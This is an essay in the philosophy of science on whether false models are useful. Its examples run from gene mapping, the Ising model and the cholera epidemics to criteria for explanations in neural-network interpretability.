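A mechanic knows what parts a car contains, but someone studying an opaque system starts out more like Prout's followers, and may have to discover which faults are possible while looking for the actual one. Researchers can also look in the wrong place out of habit. Wimsatt observes that those who explain a system by its parts tend to add more detail about the parts when their model fails, even if the error is that they have described the system's surroundings too simply. This may make the model more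 elaborate without correcting the error.

### Models that are wrong about what exists

Wimsatt expects little from models that are wrong about what exists. He says some models are so wrong, or have flaws so hard to analyse, that researchers should look elsewhere. This follows from the rest of his account, because a researcher who uses a model as a template must assume that it is incomplete rather than mistaken. The main evidence for that assumption is that the model's predictions have roughly the right shape. Muller's measurements rise and level off much as Haldane's equation predicts. If they had looked quite different, subtracting one from the other and naming the remainder would have made no sense.

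The dispute over gene mapping included a model of this bad kind. In 1917 Richard Goldschmidt proposed that genes leave the chromosome to do their work in the cell and then return, each drawn to its own place by a specific force. Two versions of the same gene would have similar forces, so they would occasionally return to each other's places, which would explain the new combinations. Sturtevant replied that an exchange at one gene should then be unrelated to exchanges at its neighbours, whereas the data showed that neighbouring genes cross over together. Calvin Bridges, another of Morgan's colleagues, pointed out that a gene that strays in 1 per cent of cases should return to its proper place in 99 per cent of cases in the next generation, but this did not happen.

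Goldschmidt's model was of some use even though its forces did not exist. Nobody seems to have thought of Sturtevant's test until Goldschmidt's proposal made it necessary, and the test strengthened the case that genes are arranged in a line. This fits Wimsatt's list, which includes false models that suggest new tests of better ones. But it helped people who already had a better model. Goldschmidt could not have corrected his theory by adjusting the strength of a force or the timing of a gene's return, because the error was in positing the forces at all. A researcher with only Goldschmidt's model would have learned from these two failures that it was wrong, but very little about what to try instead. Whether this holds for such models in general is a historical question, and several famous theories about things that do not exist were more successful than Goldschmidt's.

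## The view that a model can be useful whether or not its theory is true

Wimsatt ties a model's usefulness to how much of it is right. Several philosophers loosen that tie, and some people who work with false models would cut it altogether. Their case runs roughly like this:

1. People judge a model by its results, such as good predictions, helpful explanations or experiments worth doing.
2. Some models give good results although the theory behind them is false.
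3. So good results do not prove that the theory behind a model is true.
4. If people replaced the false theory with a true one, the results would be no better.
5. So a model is just as useful whether or not its theory is true.

Of the three claims about false models, step 2 is the weakest, step 3 is stronger and step 5 is the strongest. Step 5 depends on premise 4, which no list of useful false models can establish. A defender therefore has to argue for premise 4 separately, and most of the philosophers cited for the view do not.

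### Fictions and the observable world

In *The Philosophy of ‘As If’* (1911), the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger argued that the world is too complex to deal with directly, so people invent simpler ideas and reason as if these were true. He distinguished these fictions from hypotheses, which scientists think may be true and expect experience to settle. Scientists who use a fiction know it is false but keep it because they cannot do without it.

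On Vaihinger's account, nobody should treat a fiction's success as evidence that it describes the world, which supports step 3. But his account covers only falsehoods that people have already recognised, and someone studying a system that nobody understands often can't tell whether they are using a fiction or a hypothesis.

Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism (1980) avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to know which theories are false. Frigg and Nguyen explain in *Mirrors Without Warnings* that, on this view, we should take a successful theory literally but believe only its claims about the observable world, and stay agnostic about the rest. Van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable. A physicist can use the theory of electrons to predict the tracks in a cloud chamber without believing in electrons.

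This too supports step 3 but falls well short of supporting step 5. Empirical adequacy is a demanding kind of truth, since it covers observations that nobody has made yet. Van Fraassen holds that science can succeed without belief in unobservable things, but not that it would succeed equally well with any story about them.

### Falsehoods worth keeping

In *True Enough*, Catherine Elgin rejects veritism, the view that a claim must be true to be acceptable as part of our knowledge. Science is full of what she calls felicitous falsehoods, inaccurate representations that still serve their purpose.

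One of her examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, which assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with no mutation, migration or natural selection. Suppose a gene has two forms, A and a, and 60 per cent of the copies in the population are A. In the next generation, the share of individuals with two copies of A is 0.6² = 0.36, the share with one of each is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the share with two copies of a is 0.4² = 0.16. Form A again makes up 0.36 plus half of 0.48, or 0.60, of the copies, so all these shares stay the same in later generations.

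No real population is even close to this, since none is nearly infinite. But suppose a biologist finds shares of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.26. Form A still makes up 60 per cent of the copies, but there are far fewer mixed individuals than the model predicts. Perhaps she is looking at two groups that seldom interbreed. Wimsatt would say that she has used the model as a template. Elgin adds that biologists have no reason to look forward to discarding the model, because understanding what evolution does includes knowing what would happen without evolution.

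Elgin still requires a claim to be true enough, meaning that its errors must be safe to neglect for the purpose at hand. Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it enters glass or water, holds exactly only for materials that have the same optical properties in every direction, but it is true enough of many others.

Frigg and Nguyen think that Elgin gives up too much, because a model like Hardy–Weinberg is false only if someone reads it literally. In their view, a model comes with a key, as a map does. On a map with a scale of one millimetre to ten miles, Chicago and London are about 40 centimetres apart, and a reader who knows the scale infers a distance of 4,000 miles. Nobody would call the map false for showing them 40 centimetres apart. If this is right, many of the examples offered for step 2 are accurate models that philosophers have misread. But reading a model this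 way requires knowing its key. Engineers who test model ships must first find out how water resistance changes with size, and when the target is poorly understood, the key may be missing.

In *The Diverse Aims of Science*, Angela Potochnik goes further than Elgin. She responds directly to Wimsatt and explores the idea that false models already achieve what science is for, and so are not a means to truer theories at all. She suggests that science aims at understanding, which is partly a state of mind and so depends on what the people seeking it want to know and can grasp. Her evidence is that scientists use false models even when they have more accurate ones. The ideal gas law treats a gas as points that do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation, available since 1873, accounts for the molecules' size and attraction, but scientists still use the ideal gas law to explain why a gas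 in a rigid container exerts more pressure when heated.

Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* argues that idealisations help because they are false. Biologists use game theory to explain how cooperation can benefit both partners, and the same models apply to bacteria and to governments. In these models a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, which ignores how organisms inherit traits. Adding the genetics of one species would make a model more accurate for that species, but the model would no longer show what that species has in common with the other cases.

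This is a good argument against the idea that more truth is always better, but a poor one for step 5. If an idealisation helps because it is false, then correcting it would make the model less useful, so truth does affect usefulness, although not in the way we expected. Potochnik also still requires some accuracy. She says that an idealised representation such as the ideal gas law should be approximately true, even though the assumption of point-like molecules need not be. And the same assumption can be helpful or unhelpful depending on the question. Treating a population as infinite removes chance fluctuations in its genes, which is convenient for a biologist studying something else but useless for one studying those fluctuations.

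The philosopher Adrian Currie has suggested that such models are true of patterns in the world. Potochnik agrees, but thinks veritism still fails because the scientist set out to explain a particular gas or species rather than a pattern. Philosophers who think that idealisations add only convenience would describe the same cases differently again. This part of the dispute makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use a model, since everyone in it agrees that the model has to get the pattern right.

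### Models that are false as a whole

With the ideal gas law, we can at least identify the false assumptions. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that many models have false parts that can't be removed to leave a true remainder. He calls these models holistic distortions because they misrepresent the parts of the target, how those parts interact and even the factors that produce the behaviour in question.

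When a liquid boils, its density drops abruptly at a certain temperature. Physicists calculate properties like density by adding up contributions from all the possible arrangements of the particles. For any finite number of particles, the total changes smoothly with temperature. The abrupt drop appears only if physicists let the number of particles go to infinity, which they call taking the thermodynamic limit. If they corrected this assumption by using the finite number of particles in a real liquid, the calculation would no longer produce the drop they wanted to explain.

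This may not show much, because a litre of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, and with so many the smooth change is too steep for any instrument to distinguish from a jump. The infinite model gets the density almost exactly right even though it is badly wrong about the number of molecules. Still, Rice is correct that nobody can do the calculation without the assumption, and he finds the same thing in evolutionary biology. Biologists often assume an infinite population, offspring that perfectly resemble their parents and selection pressures that never change, because otherwise they could not apply the statistical theorems they rely on.

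Rice uses universality to explain how people can learn from such a model even if it is wrong about nearly everything. Universality is the fact that systems made of very different things can behave in the same way on a large scale. Rice expects different kinds of model to need different justifications, but universality is the one he works out.

### A model of magnets that works for fluids

Physicists have a famous example in the Ising model. Imagine a grid with a tiny magnet at each point, which can point only up or down. Two neighbours have less energy if they point the same way, so they tend to agree, while heat makes them flip at random. At high temperatures the ups and downs cancel out. Below a critical temperature, T_c, one direction wins and the whole grid becomes magnetised. Just below T_c, the magnetisation M follows a simple rule:

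M is proportional to (1 − T/T_c)^β

The number β is called a critical exponent. It describes how quickly the magnetisation disappears as the temperature rises towards T_c.

The grid can also serve as a crude picture of a fluid if "up" means that a molecule occupies the point and "down" means that the point is empty. Dense regions then represent liquid and sparse ones vapour. In a sealed container, liquid and vapour grow more alike as the temperature rises, until the difference between them vanishes at a critical temperature. The difference in their densities corresponds to M. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, including neon, oxygen and methane, after scaling each by its own critical temperature and density. The points fell on nearly the same curve, with an exponent of about one third, close to the 0.326 given by the three-dimensional Ising model.

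To see what the exponent means in practice, take a fluid that is 1 per cent below its critical temperature and warm it until it is 0.1 per cent below. The difference in density should shrink to 10^(−β) of what it was:

| System or model | β | Difference remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Real fluids | about 0.33 | 47% |
| Ising model, three-dimensional grid | 0.326 | 47% |
| Van der Waals equation | 0.5 | 32% |
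| Ising model, flat grid | 0.125 | 75% |
| Three-dimensional grid, magnets free to point in any direction | about 0.37 | 43% |

Near a fluid's critical point, the Ising model works much better than the van der Waals equation, even though it looks less realistic. The Ising model puts molecules on a grid that doesn't exist, whereas in the van der Waals equation they have a size, attract one another and can be anywhere. But the van der Waals equation treats each molecule as if only the average attraction of all the others acted on it, so it leaves out the large patches of denser and thinner fluid that form near the critical point.

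Physicists can explain why the grid does no harm. Using a method called renormalisation, they divide a system into small blocks and replace each block with a single average unit. The new system has fewer parts but the same large-scale behaviour. Each time they repeat this, the differences of detail between systems matter less, and many systems that began very differently end up at the same place, called a fixed point. Systems that share a fixed point belong to the same universality class. Ordinary fluids and the three-dimensional Ising model are in one class.

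Universality classes provide an argument for premise 4. If a fluid belongs to the Ising class, a complete and true theory of its molecules would yield the same exponent as the Ising model, 0.326. A physicist who wants only the exponent would therefore gain nothing by using the true theory, which would take more work. But this holds only for quantities that are the same throughout the class, and most are not. The critical temperature, for example, is about 5 degrees above absolute zero for helium and about 647 for water. Anyone who needs it has to measure it or learn something about the molecules.

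### Is membership of a class a truth about the target?

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Batterman and Rice defended this kind of explanation. They argued that such models are explanatory because of an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, not because the models have features in common with real systems. Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objected that belonging to the same universality class is itself a feature that the model and the real system have in common. If so, the model still explains by getting something right, though at a more abstract level.

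The exponents in the table strengthen the objection. With a flat grid, or with magnets that can point in any direction, the model gives the wrong exponent for a fluid. So the successful model is right about the number of dimensions, the short range of the forces, and the fact that a single number can describe the difference between the two states. Batterman and Rice's main example is similar. In their model of fluid flow, particles move in six directions on a hexagonal grid and turn 60 degrees in certain collisions. The model reproduces the way a real fluid flows through a pipe, faster in the middle than at the sides. Batterman and Rice themselves identify what it shares with real fluids: particles affect only their neighbours, certain quantities are conserved, and the laws have certain symmetries.

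McKenna defends Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. He says they never denied that there are common features. They wanted to know why different systems behave alike, and pointing to a shared feature doesn't explain why that feature matters or why the differences don't. Without the renormalisation argument, the match between the grid and a real fluid might be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far to rely on it. However, Povich (2018) argues in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* that renormalisation cannot answer their questions by itself.

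McKenna's reply may well succeed as a point about explanation, but it does not support the view that truth makes no difference to usefulness. The Ising model would be useless for fluids if it were wrong about the few features that define the class. To be useful, then, a model may have to be right about only a few things, and they may not be the ones we would expect from its picture of the target.

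Rice (2022), in *Leveraging Distortions*, treats whether a model and its target share a class as an empirical question. He considers two models of a person's lifetime income, one based only on the person's years of education and the other also on the parents' education. If the parents' education makes no real difference to the pattern of interest, both models are probably in the same class as the real population; otherwise, the simpler model is not. So we have to learn something about the target before we can tell whether a model's falsehoods are harmless.

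Climate scientists looked for evidence before trusting a borrowed model of the ponds that form on melting Arctic sea ice. They compared the area and perimeter of a very large number of ponds. Small ponds have simple outlines, so a pond with four times the area has about twice the perimeter. Above roughly 100 square metres, the outlines become so convoluted that four times the area means about four times the perimeter. This change resembles a phase transition, which led the researchers to borrow mathematics from other systems that have one. Such a resemblance is weaker evidence than an exponent that matches to two decimal places.

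Another of Rice's examples lets us directly compare models that include more of the truth with models that include less. Eiders are sea ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. They dive most at the beginning and end of each foraging period, when the current is strong and diving is least profitable. Heath and colleagues divided a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into one-minute steps, at each of which a model duck could dive, rest on the water or climb out onto the ice. They then worked out which sequence of choices would gain the most energy. A model based on the time available predicted the ducks' behaviour less well, and so did one based on how profitable each dive was. The best predictions came from a model that also included the energy used to digest the mussels and the limits that digestion sets. Rice emphasises how badly such models misrepresent evolution, and he may be right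 that this did no harm, but the biologists improved their predictions by adding true information about the ducks' digestion.

### Fake frameworks

Some people outside philosophy who rely on doubtful models also hold a version of this view. *In praise of fake frameworks*, an essay by Valentine on the web forum LessWrong, recommends using ways of seeing the world that are probably or obviously wrong. The method is to assume that a framework is false but use it anyway, inside what Valentine calls a mental sandbox, so that its claims don't spread to one's other beliefs.

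His main example comes from aikido, a Japanese martial art. His teachers told him to "extend ki", supposedly an energy that flows through the body. This made no sense to him as physics, but he did as they said and learned to move the way they wanted. More than ten years passed before he could explain the technique in terms of body mechanics and how the brain represents movement. In a later comment, he says he still teaches with ki because talking about mechanics doesn't have the same effect. He compares it to a choir teacher telling singers to imagine landing on a high note from above. This is one person's experience, and he admits there may be better ways of teaching that he hasn't noticed.

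Labelling a framework "fake" mainly protects against treating its success as proof that it is true. Valentine starts with the popular belief that there are two kinds of people, extroverts and introverts. Psychologists did find that many of the associated traits go together, but traits can do so without dividing people into two groups, and extraversion seems to be a matter of degree. Someone who believed in the two types might still take the finding as confirmation, and Valentine says he could easily have done so himself. A person who has labelled the idea fake is more likely to check each part of it separately. The label may also make it easier to put the framework down. Valentine thinks people who see personality types as simply real have trouble noticing anything about a person that the types leave out.

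This protection is limited because the label doesn't identify which part of a framework is false. Valentine weakens it further by suggesting that we think of roads, molecules and quarks as fake too, since a label applied to everything gives no reason to be more careful with ki than with quarks. He also says that how to use an obviously wrong framework without damaging one's other beliefs is an open question, and his best answer is to try the sandbox.

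The larger problem is that a framework directs people's attention whether or not they believe it. Valentine points out that psychologists would never have developed their modern measures of personality without the popular ideas about types, which is a good example of a false theory's heuristic value. But correcting the theory changed the work. If there are two types, a researcher will naturally sort people into them and compare the groups. If extraversion is a matter of degree, sorting throws away most of the information, so a researcher will want to measure how extraverted each person is.

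### When correcting the theory changed the search

The history of cholera is a clearer test of this view. In the mid-nineteenth century most British authorities believed that disease came from miasma, foul air given off by rotting matter. The theory was false but in some ways very useful. It gave people a reason to build drains and clear away filth, and it helped to persuade London to build the sewers that carried sewage out of the city from the 1860s. Cholera did not return to London after 1866, though this did not prove that the theory was true.

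The physician John Snow thought that people caught cholera by swallowing something, usually in their water. In 1854 two companies supplied water to the same streets in south London. The Lambeth company had recently moved its intake up the Thames, above the city's sewage, but Southwark and Vauxhall had not. Snow found out which company supplied the houses where people had died. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, there were 1,263 deaths in the 40,046 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall (315 per 10,000 houses) and 98 deaths in the 26,107 houses supplied by Lambeth (37 per 10,000).

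A believer in miasma had little reason to make this comparison, because neighbours with different water companies breathed the same air. William Farr, the government's leading medical statistician, studied how high each district lay above the river. He found that low-lying districts had more deaths in the epidemic of 1849, as expected if the worst air hung over the Thames. His figures were sound and the theory explained them well, but they did not lead him to investigate the water supply.

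The miasma theory was about as useful as the true theory for deciding to build the great sewers, since both gave a reason to get sewage out of the city. But the two theories had different implications for what to do with sewage until the sewers were built. In the late 1840s, reformers who wanted to get rid of the smell had London's cesspools flushed into the Thames, from which many people drank. Even if Farr had labelled miasma a fake framework and been ready to give it up, he would still have measured the height of the ground as long as he used miasma to decide what to measure.

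## The view that only the true parts of a model do the work

Scientific realists think that any useful false model succeeds because of what it gets right, and that its falsehoods are harmless at best. The miasma theory, for example, did good because it was right that sewage spread disease, but its mistake about how this happened did harm. If realists are right, the usefulness of false models is no reason to think that truth doesn't matter.

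Realists have to show this for idealisations, which people use knowing that they are false, and for false theories that their proponents believed, which is harder.

### What people claim when they ignore something

Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, argues that critics who call an assumption such as "There is no air resistance" false are evaluating the wrong claim. That sentence describes an imaginary world. A physics teacher who tells her class to ignore air resistance is making a different claim about the real world, and that claim may well be true.

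Mäki, a philosopher of economics, restates such assumptions in two ways. The first is that a factor is negligible, meaning that it exists but its effect is too small to matter for the purpose at hand. The second is that the model applies only where the factor is absent or negligible.

Suppose someone drops a steel ball from a height of ten metres. If gravity is the only force, the ball falls a distance h = ½gt² in time t, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. So:

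t = √(2h/g) = √(20/9.81) = 1.428 seconds

Air slows the ball at a rate proportional to the square of its speed v. For a steel ball two centimetres across, this deceleration is roughly 0.0029v², in metres and seconds. Adding it to the equation of motion raises the time to 1.435 seconds, so the simple model is wrong by about 7 thousandths of a second, or half a per cent.

A person with a stopwatch would never notice, because her own reactions are much less precise than that. For her purpose it is true that air resistance is negligible. It is false for someone whose electronic timer reads to a thousandth of a second. It also becomes false if the object or the height changes enough:

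| Object and height | Time without drag | Time with drag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel ball, 10 metres | 1.428 s | 1.435 s | 0.5% |
| Steel ball, 100 metres | 4.515 s | 4.735 s | 5% |
| Table-tennis ball, 10 metres | 1.428 s | 1.772 s | 19% |

The error for the table-tennis ball is large enough to measure even with a stopwatch. A physicist who knows this can use Mäki's second restatement and say that the simple formula applies only to dense objects that fall a short distance.

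Mäki's own example is the assumption that an economy has no foreign trade, which is false of almost every country. But the claim that trade has a negligible effect on the inflation rate may be true, and is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, which depends more on trade. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that economists need not worry about false assumptions if their predictions are accurate enough. Mäki, who builds on a reply to Friedman by the philosopher Alan Musgrave, thinks economists should care whether their assumptions are true, once they have worked out what the assumptions claim. He also sets a stricter standard than Elgin, who accepts claims that are true enough, because he thinks the claim that an error is negligible can be simply true.

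He does not think every excuse for a false assumption works this way. An economist might say that ignoring trade makes the equations solvable, that she will put trade back in a later version, or that a certain journal expects it. All of these may be true, but they are facts about economists rather than the economy, so on their own they don't make the assumption any less false.

The method works less well for opaque systems. To know that drag is negligible, a physicist needs at least a rough idea of how large it is. Someone who doesn't understand a system can work out what would have to be negligible for a model to succeed, without knowing whether it is. That still helps, because it replaces a vague worry about a simplification with something to measure. But the researcher has to state the model's limits in advance. If she waits until the model fails and then says she never meant it for such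 cases, she can keep any model true by shrinking the range of cases it covers.

### Convenience without understanding

Mäki shows that an idealisation can go together with a true claim, but not that the falsehood adds nothing to it. In *Idealizations and Understanding*, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) conclude that idealisations, as falsehoods, offer only convenience, by making calculations easier or drawing attention to something. They hold that all the understanding comes from the parts of a model that are approximately true.

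Sullivan and Khalifa test examples in three steps. They first show that a model's falsehood makes some work easier. Next they look for a more accurate model that takes more effort to use but provides the same understanding. Finally, they argue that the falsehood led to the right answer only because it agreed with the accurate model on the point in question.

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that idealisations help by flagging what is irrelevant. In deriving the ideal gas law, physicists assume that molecules do not interact, and this shows vividly that interactions make no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan and Khalifa reply with an equation that includes the interactions:

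PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature, N the number of molecules and k a constant. B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three, and so on. If only the 1 is kept on the right, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. In a thin gas V is large, so the other terms are close to zero, and a physicist can see that interactions are irrelevant without pretending that they don't exist. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the pair term is about 0.5 per cent. At twenty times that pressure it is about 10 per cent, and someone relying on the ideal gas law would wrongly believe that interactions still didn't matter. The idealisation is therefore a good guide only where it agrees with the accurate equation.

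A defender of Strevens might answer that, without the idealisation, people would have been less likely to notice that a factor is irrelevant. In reply, Sullivan and Khalifa imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished him. This fiction leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with any value as knowledge. The example is a fair reply about knowledge, but a weaker one for someone who has to decide what to investigate, since that person may be quite happy with a silly idea that leads to a truth.

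Alisa Bokulich's example is harder to dismiss because the fiction seems to explain something. A ball on a frictionless, stadium-shaped billiard table usually bounces around chaotically, but a few shots make it repeat a simple path forever, such as a rectangle or a bow tie. A quantum particle in an enclosure of the same shape has no such path, because its position and momentum are never both definite. Yet the particle is often most likely to turn up along the paths that the ball would repeat. Bokulich thinks physicists understand this better by using the imaginary paths than by solving the quantum equations on a computer, because the paths let them work out what would happen if things were different.

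Sullivan and Khalifa object that Bokulich gives no example of a question that only the paths can answer. A physicist can instead change the numbers on a computer and see what happens. Physicists have also derived the pattern from quantum theory alone, in a way that shows why the imaginary paths are reliable. Bokulich requires a key for translating statements about the fiction into statements about what is really there, so she comes close to admitting that the fiction works by standing for something true. Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that her view appeals to people because they confuse understanding a model with understanding the world, even though a model can be easy to follow and completely wrong.

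Sullivan and Khalifa treat the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation in the same way. Schelling placed two kinds of people on a grid and let each person move whenever fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours were of the same kind. The grid ended up segregated, although nobody wanted more than 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like them. Some philosophers say that the model isolates the effect of people's preferences by leaving out everything else, including the cost of moving and the laws that kept cities like Baltimore segregated. Sullivan and Khalifa point to later models that used surveys of people's preferences and still showed that preferences play a part. If the surveys had shown that racist institutions and prejudice caused all segregation, we would have learned nothing about its actual causes from Schelling's grid. Others, including Rice, say that such models can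 show what is possible. But the claim that something could happen is true if it could happen, so this is no reason to credit a falsehood.

Sullivan and Khalifa argue only that we can read the existing accounts of idealisation their way, and that anyone who wants to credit falsehoods with more must argue for it. In each of their cases, someone had already built the accurate model. Schelling published his grid in 1971, and the survey studies they cite date from the 1990s. William Clark, who wrote the first of these studies, called it a test of Schelling's model in its title. This evidence shows why people could trust the grid, but researchers looked for some of it because of the grid.

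### Theories that were wrong about what exists

None of this helps someone who believed in caloric. He thought the fluid existed, so he was not using the word as shorthand for a true claim about negligible effects. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists later rejected. He was challenging the realists' favourite argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

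Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied that realists should defend parts of theories rather than whole ones. They argued that a rejected theory's successes came from parts that later theories kept. Philosophers call this position selective realism. Badino defines it as the thesis that some wisely chosen assumptions are essential to science, so we can take them to be at least approximately true. He says we should generally favour the assumptions that scientists used to make successful predictions, but philosophers disagree fiercely about how to choose them.

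Bohr's model of the atom illustrates this view. In the model, the remaining electron of a charged helium atom can have only the energies −13.6 × 4/n² electronvolts, where n is a whole number and 4 is the square of the charge on the nucleus. An electron that drops from n = 4 to n = 3 gives off 13.6 × 4 × (1/9 − 1/16) = 2.64 electronvolts as light with a wavelength of about 469 nanometres. Fowler had produced a spectral line at that wavelength. The calculation does not use the orbits. Physicists later gave up the orbits and kept the energies, so a selective realist would say that the energies were responsible for the model's success.

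Kyle Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, objects that this strategy is unconvincing unless we can identify the idle parts of a theory in advance. We know that the orbits were dispensable because we know what happened next. If "the parts that did the work" just means the parts we still believe, then naturally we find them to be true. Stanford argues that the existing criteria fail, because Kitcher's would count every theoretical assumption as idle, and the cases Psillos relies on, caloric and the ether that was supposed to carry light, refute his.

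This objection is a much more serious problem for someone studying an opaque system than for a historian, because the investigator cannot act on the advice to rely on the true parts. In 1914 the orbits seemed to contribute to the success of Bohr's model, since he had derived the energies from them by balancing the pull of the nucleus against the electron's circular motion. Physicists spent much of the next decade elaborating the orbits, with some success, but in the early 1920s they failed to get the right energies for an ordinary helium atom, which has two electrons.

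The realist's best reply to Laudan is to show only that certain parts of a theory don't deserve belief, because the successful prediction follows from weaker assumptions. She doesn't need to say which parts do deserve belief, and she doesn't need hindsight. A physicist in 1914 could have noticed that the wavelength follows from the list of energies and the rule about jumps, whatever the electron does in between. He could then have concluded that finding the line in pure helium supported the energies but gave the orbits no further support.

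Crediting a model's success only to its true parts works as a rule for deciding what to believe. It is less helpful for deciding what to try next, because an assumption that is enough to derive a prediction may not be enough to make anyone think of it. Bohr expected the energies to depend on the square of the nuclear charge because he had worked out the orbits. The prediction can be derived without the orbits, but Bohr quite possibly would not have thought of it without them.

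### Real parts in a neural network

A version of realism has also reached the study of neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level: it explains the network itself, and not the larger software system around it, which may include tools or a method for choosing among the network's suggested words.
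- It is ontic: the things it mentions really exist in the network, as far as anyone knows.
- It is causal-mechanistic: it follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- It is falsifiable: it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because the ether does not exist. If someone says that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms, the atoms are real but the explanation gives no chain of causes.

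These conditions exclude reading the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, which is not model-level. They also exclude sorting a network's inputs into clusters and predicting that it will treat similar ones alike, which is not causal-mechanistic. The ontic condition excludes some explanations that researchers take seriously. For example, some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. Varma and colleagues explained this by supposing that the circuits for the rule are more efficient than those for memorising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation is not ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. That seems strict, since physicists explain a great deal by the temperature of a gas, even though no single molecule has a temperature. In their second paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that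 a mechanism can include entities that exist only at a higher level, so whether a quantity like efficiency qualifies may need to be argued case by case.

It is also hard to know whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher thinks that a pattern of activations represents that a text is in French. The pattern must carry information about whether the text is in French. The network must do worse at relevant tasks if she removes that information. And if she inserts the pattern while the network is processing an English text, it must become more likely to treat the text as French. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if the patterns pass these tests and an explanation also predicts the activations at layer after layer, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match what the network does.

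This repeats the miracle argument, so Laudan's list of successful theories that turned out to be false counts against it too. But researchers who study networks have an advantage over Bohr, because they can switch off a component to see whether it is idle instead of waiting for a better theory. That partly meets Stanford's demand, though it tests the components and not the concepts that the researcher used to pick them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches a network's workings.

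Nor do the conditions always settle which explanation to accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups that studied the same kind of network on the same mathematical task. Both produced explanations that appeared to meet the conditions, but the mechanisms they described were incompatible. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list virtues that they think make an explanation more likely to be true:

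| Virtue | What the explanation does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the observed data probable |
| Precision | Makes narrow predictions that rule a lot out |
| Prior probability | Fits what people already had reason to believe |
| Descriptiveness and power | Does well on accuracy and precision for each observation taken separately |
| Co-explanation and unification | Accounts for observations together better than it does one at a time |
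| Consistency | Contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | Mentions few things, or needs only a short description or program |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts data that nobody had when they devised it |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that a test could refute |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse with any small change, once added complexity counts against it |
| Lawfulness | Draws on general principles |

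They think the most important criteria for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and they find that the most popular methods fall short on these. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few candidate features. Researchers can keep adding features without much justification, and some of the features hardly affect what the original network does. Circuits are groups of components that perform a task together. Explanations based on circuits are accurate and testable, but researchers tend to study each circuit in isolation. A method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a network's performance, does best by their criteria, but nobody yet knows how to make it work for much larger networks.

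One example that challenges a simple version of realism is a complete record of every calculation a network makes on a given input. The record is true in every detail and meets all four conditions, but it is nearly useless because it is as complicated as the network. Even if a model's usefulness comes entirely from its true parts, adding more of them does not always make it more useful.

Simplicity therefore seems to conflict with the ontic condition, especially since Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that may use idealisations. Mäki's method offers a way to reconcile simplicity with the condition. The simple account of the falling ball mentions only the ball and gravity, which are real, and adds that the air is negligible. An explanation of a network can likewise meet the condition if it explicitly leaves out small effects, but not if it relies on something that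 isn't in the network.

### Does this leave room for false models in the search?

This view allows models that are not literally true to guide investigation, and most of these realists say so or imply it. Sullivan and Khalifa discuss only how we understand phenomena, and they leave open whether idealisations have some other value for knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the methods they exclude could still be useful in practice, or as inputs to mechanistic work. For example, a researcher might read a language model's written reasoning, guess how it solved a problem, and then look for that method in the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions apply to her final explanation, not to where she got the idea.

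A realist who stops there can't explain how to choose a model for the search. She could make the bolder claim that whenever a false model leads to a good experiment, it does so because of one of its true parts. Bohr's model fits this claim well enough, since he was right about the charge on the nucleus. Schelling's does too, since people do have preferences about their neighbours.

Goldschmidt's theory of gene exchange is harder to reconcile with this view, because his imaginary forces prompted Sturtevant's test. A realist can point out that Goldschmidt was right to give each gene its own place on the chromosome, and that the test would have made no sense without that assumption. But Morgan's group already believed this, and it had not led them to the test.

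## Historical tests: heat engines, light and the nerve membrane

Goldschmidt's theory of gene exchange failed almost at once. False theories that worked for decades are a harder test, and Laudan listed twelve of them in 1981: the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the humours of medicine, the effluvia of early electrical theory, catastrophist geology with its universal flood, phlogiston, caloric, a theory that heat is vibration, vital forces in physiology, the electromagnetic ether, the optical ether, circular inertia and spontaneous generation. Laudan thought he could add many more.

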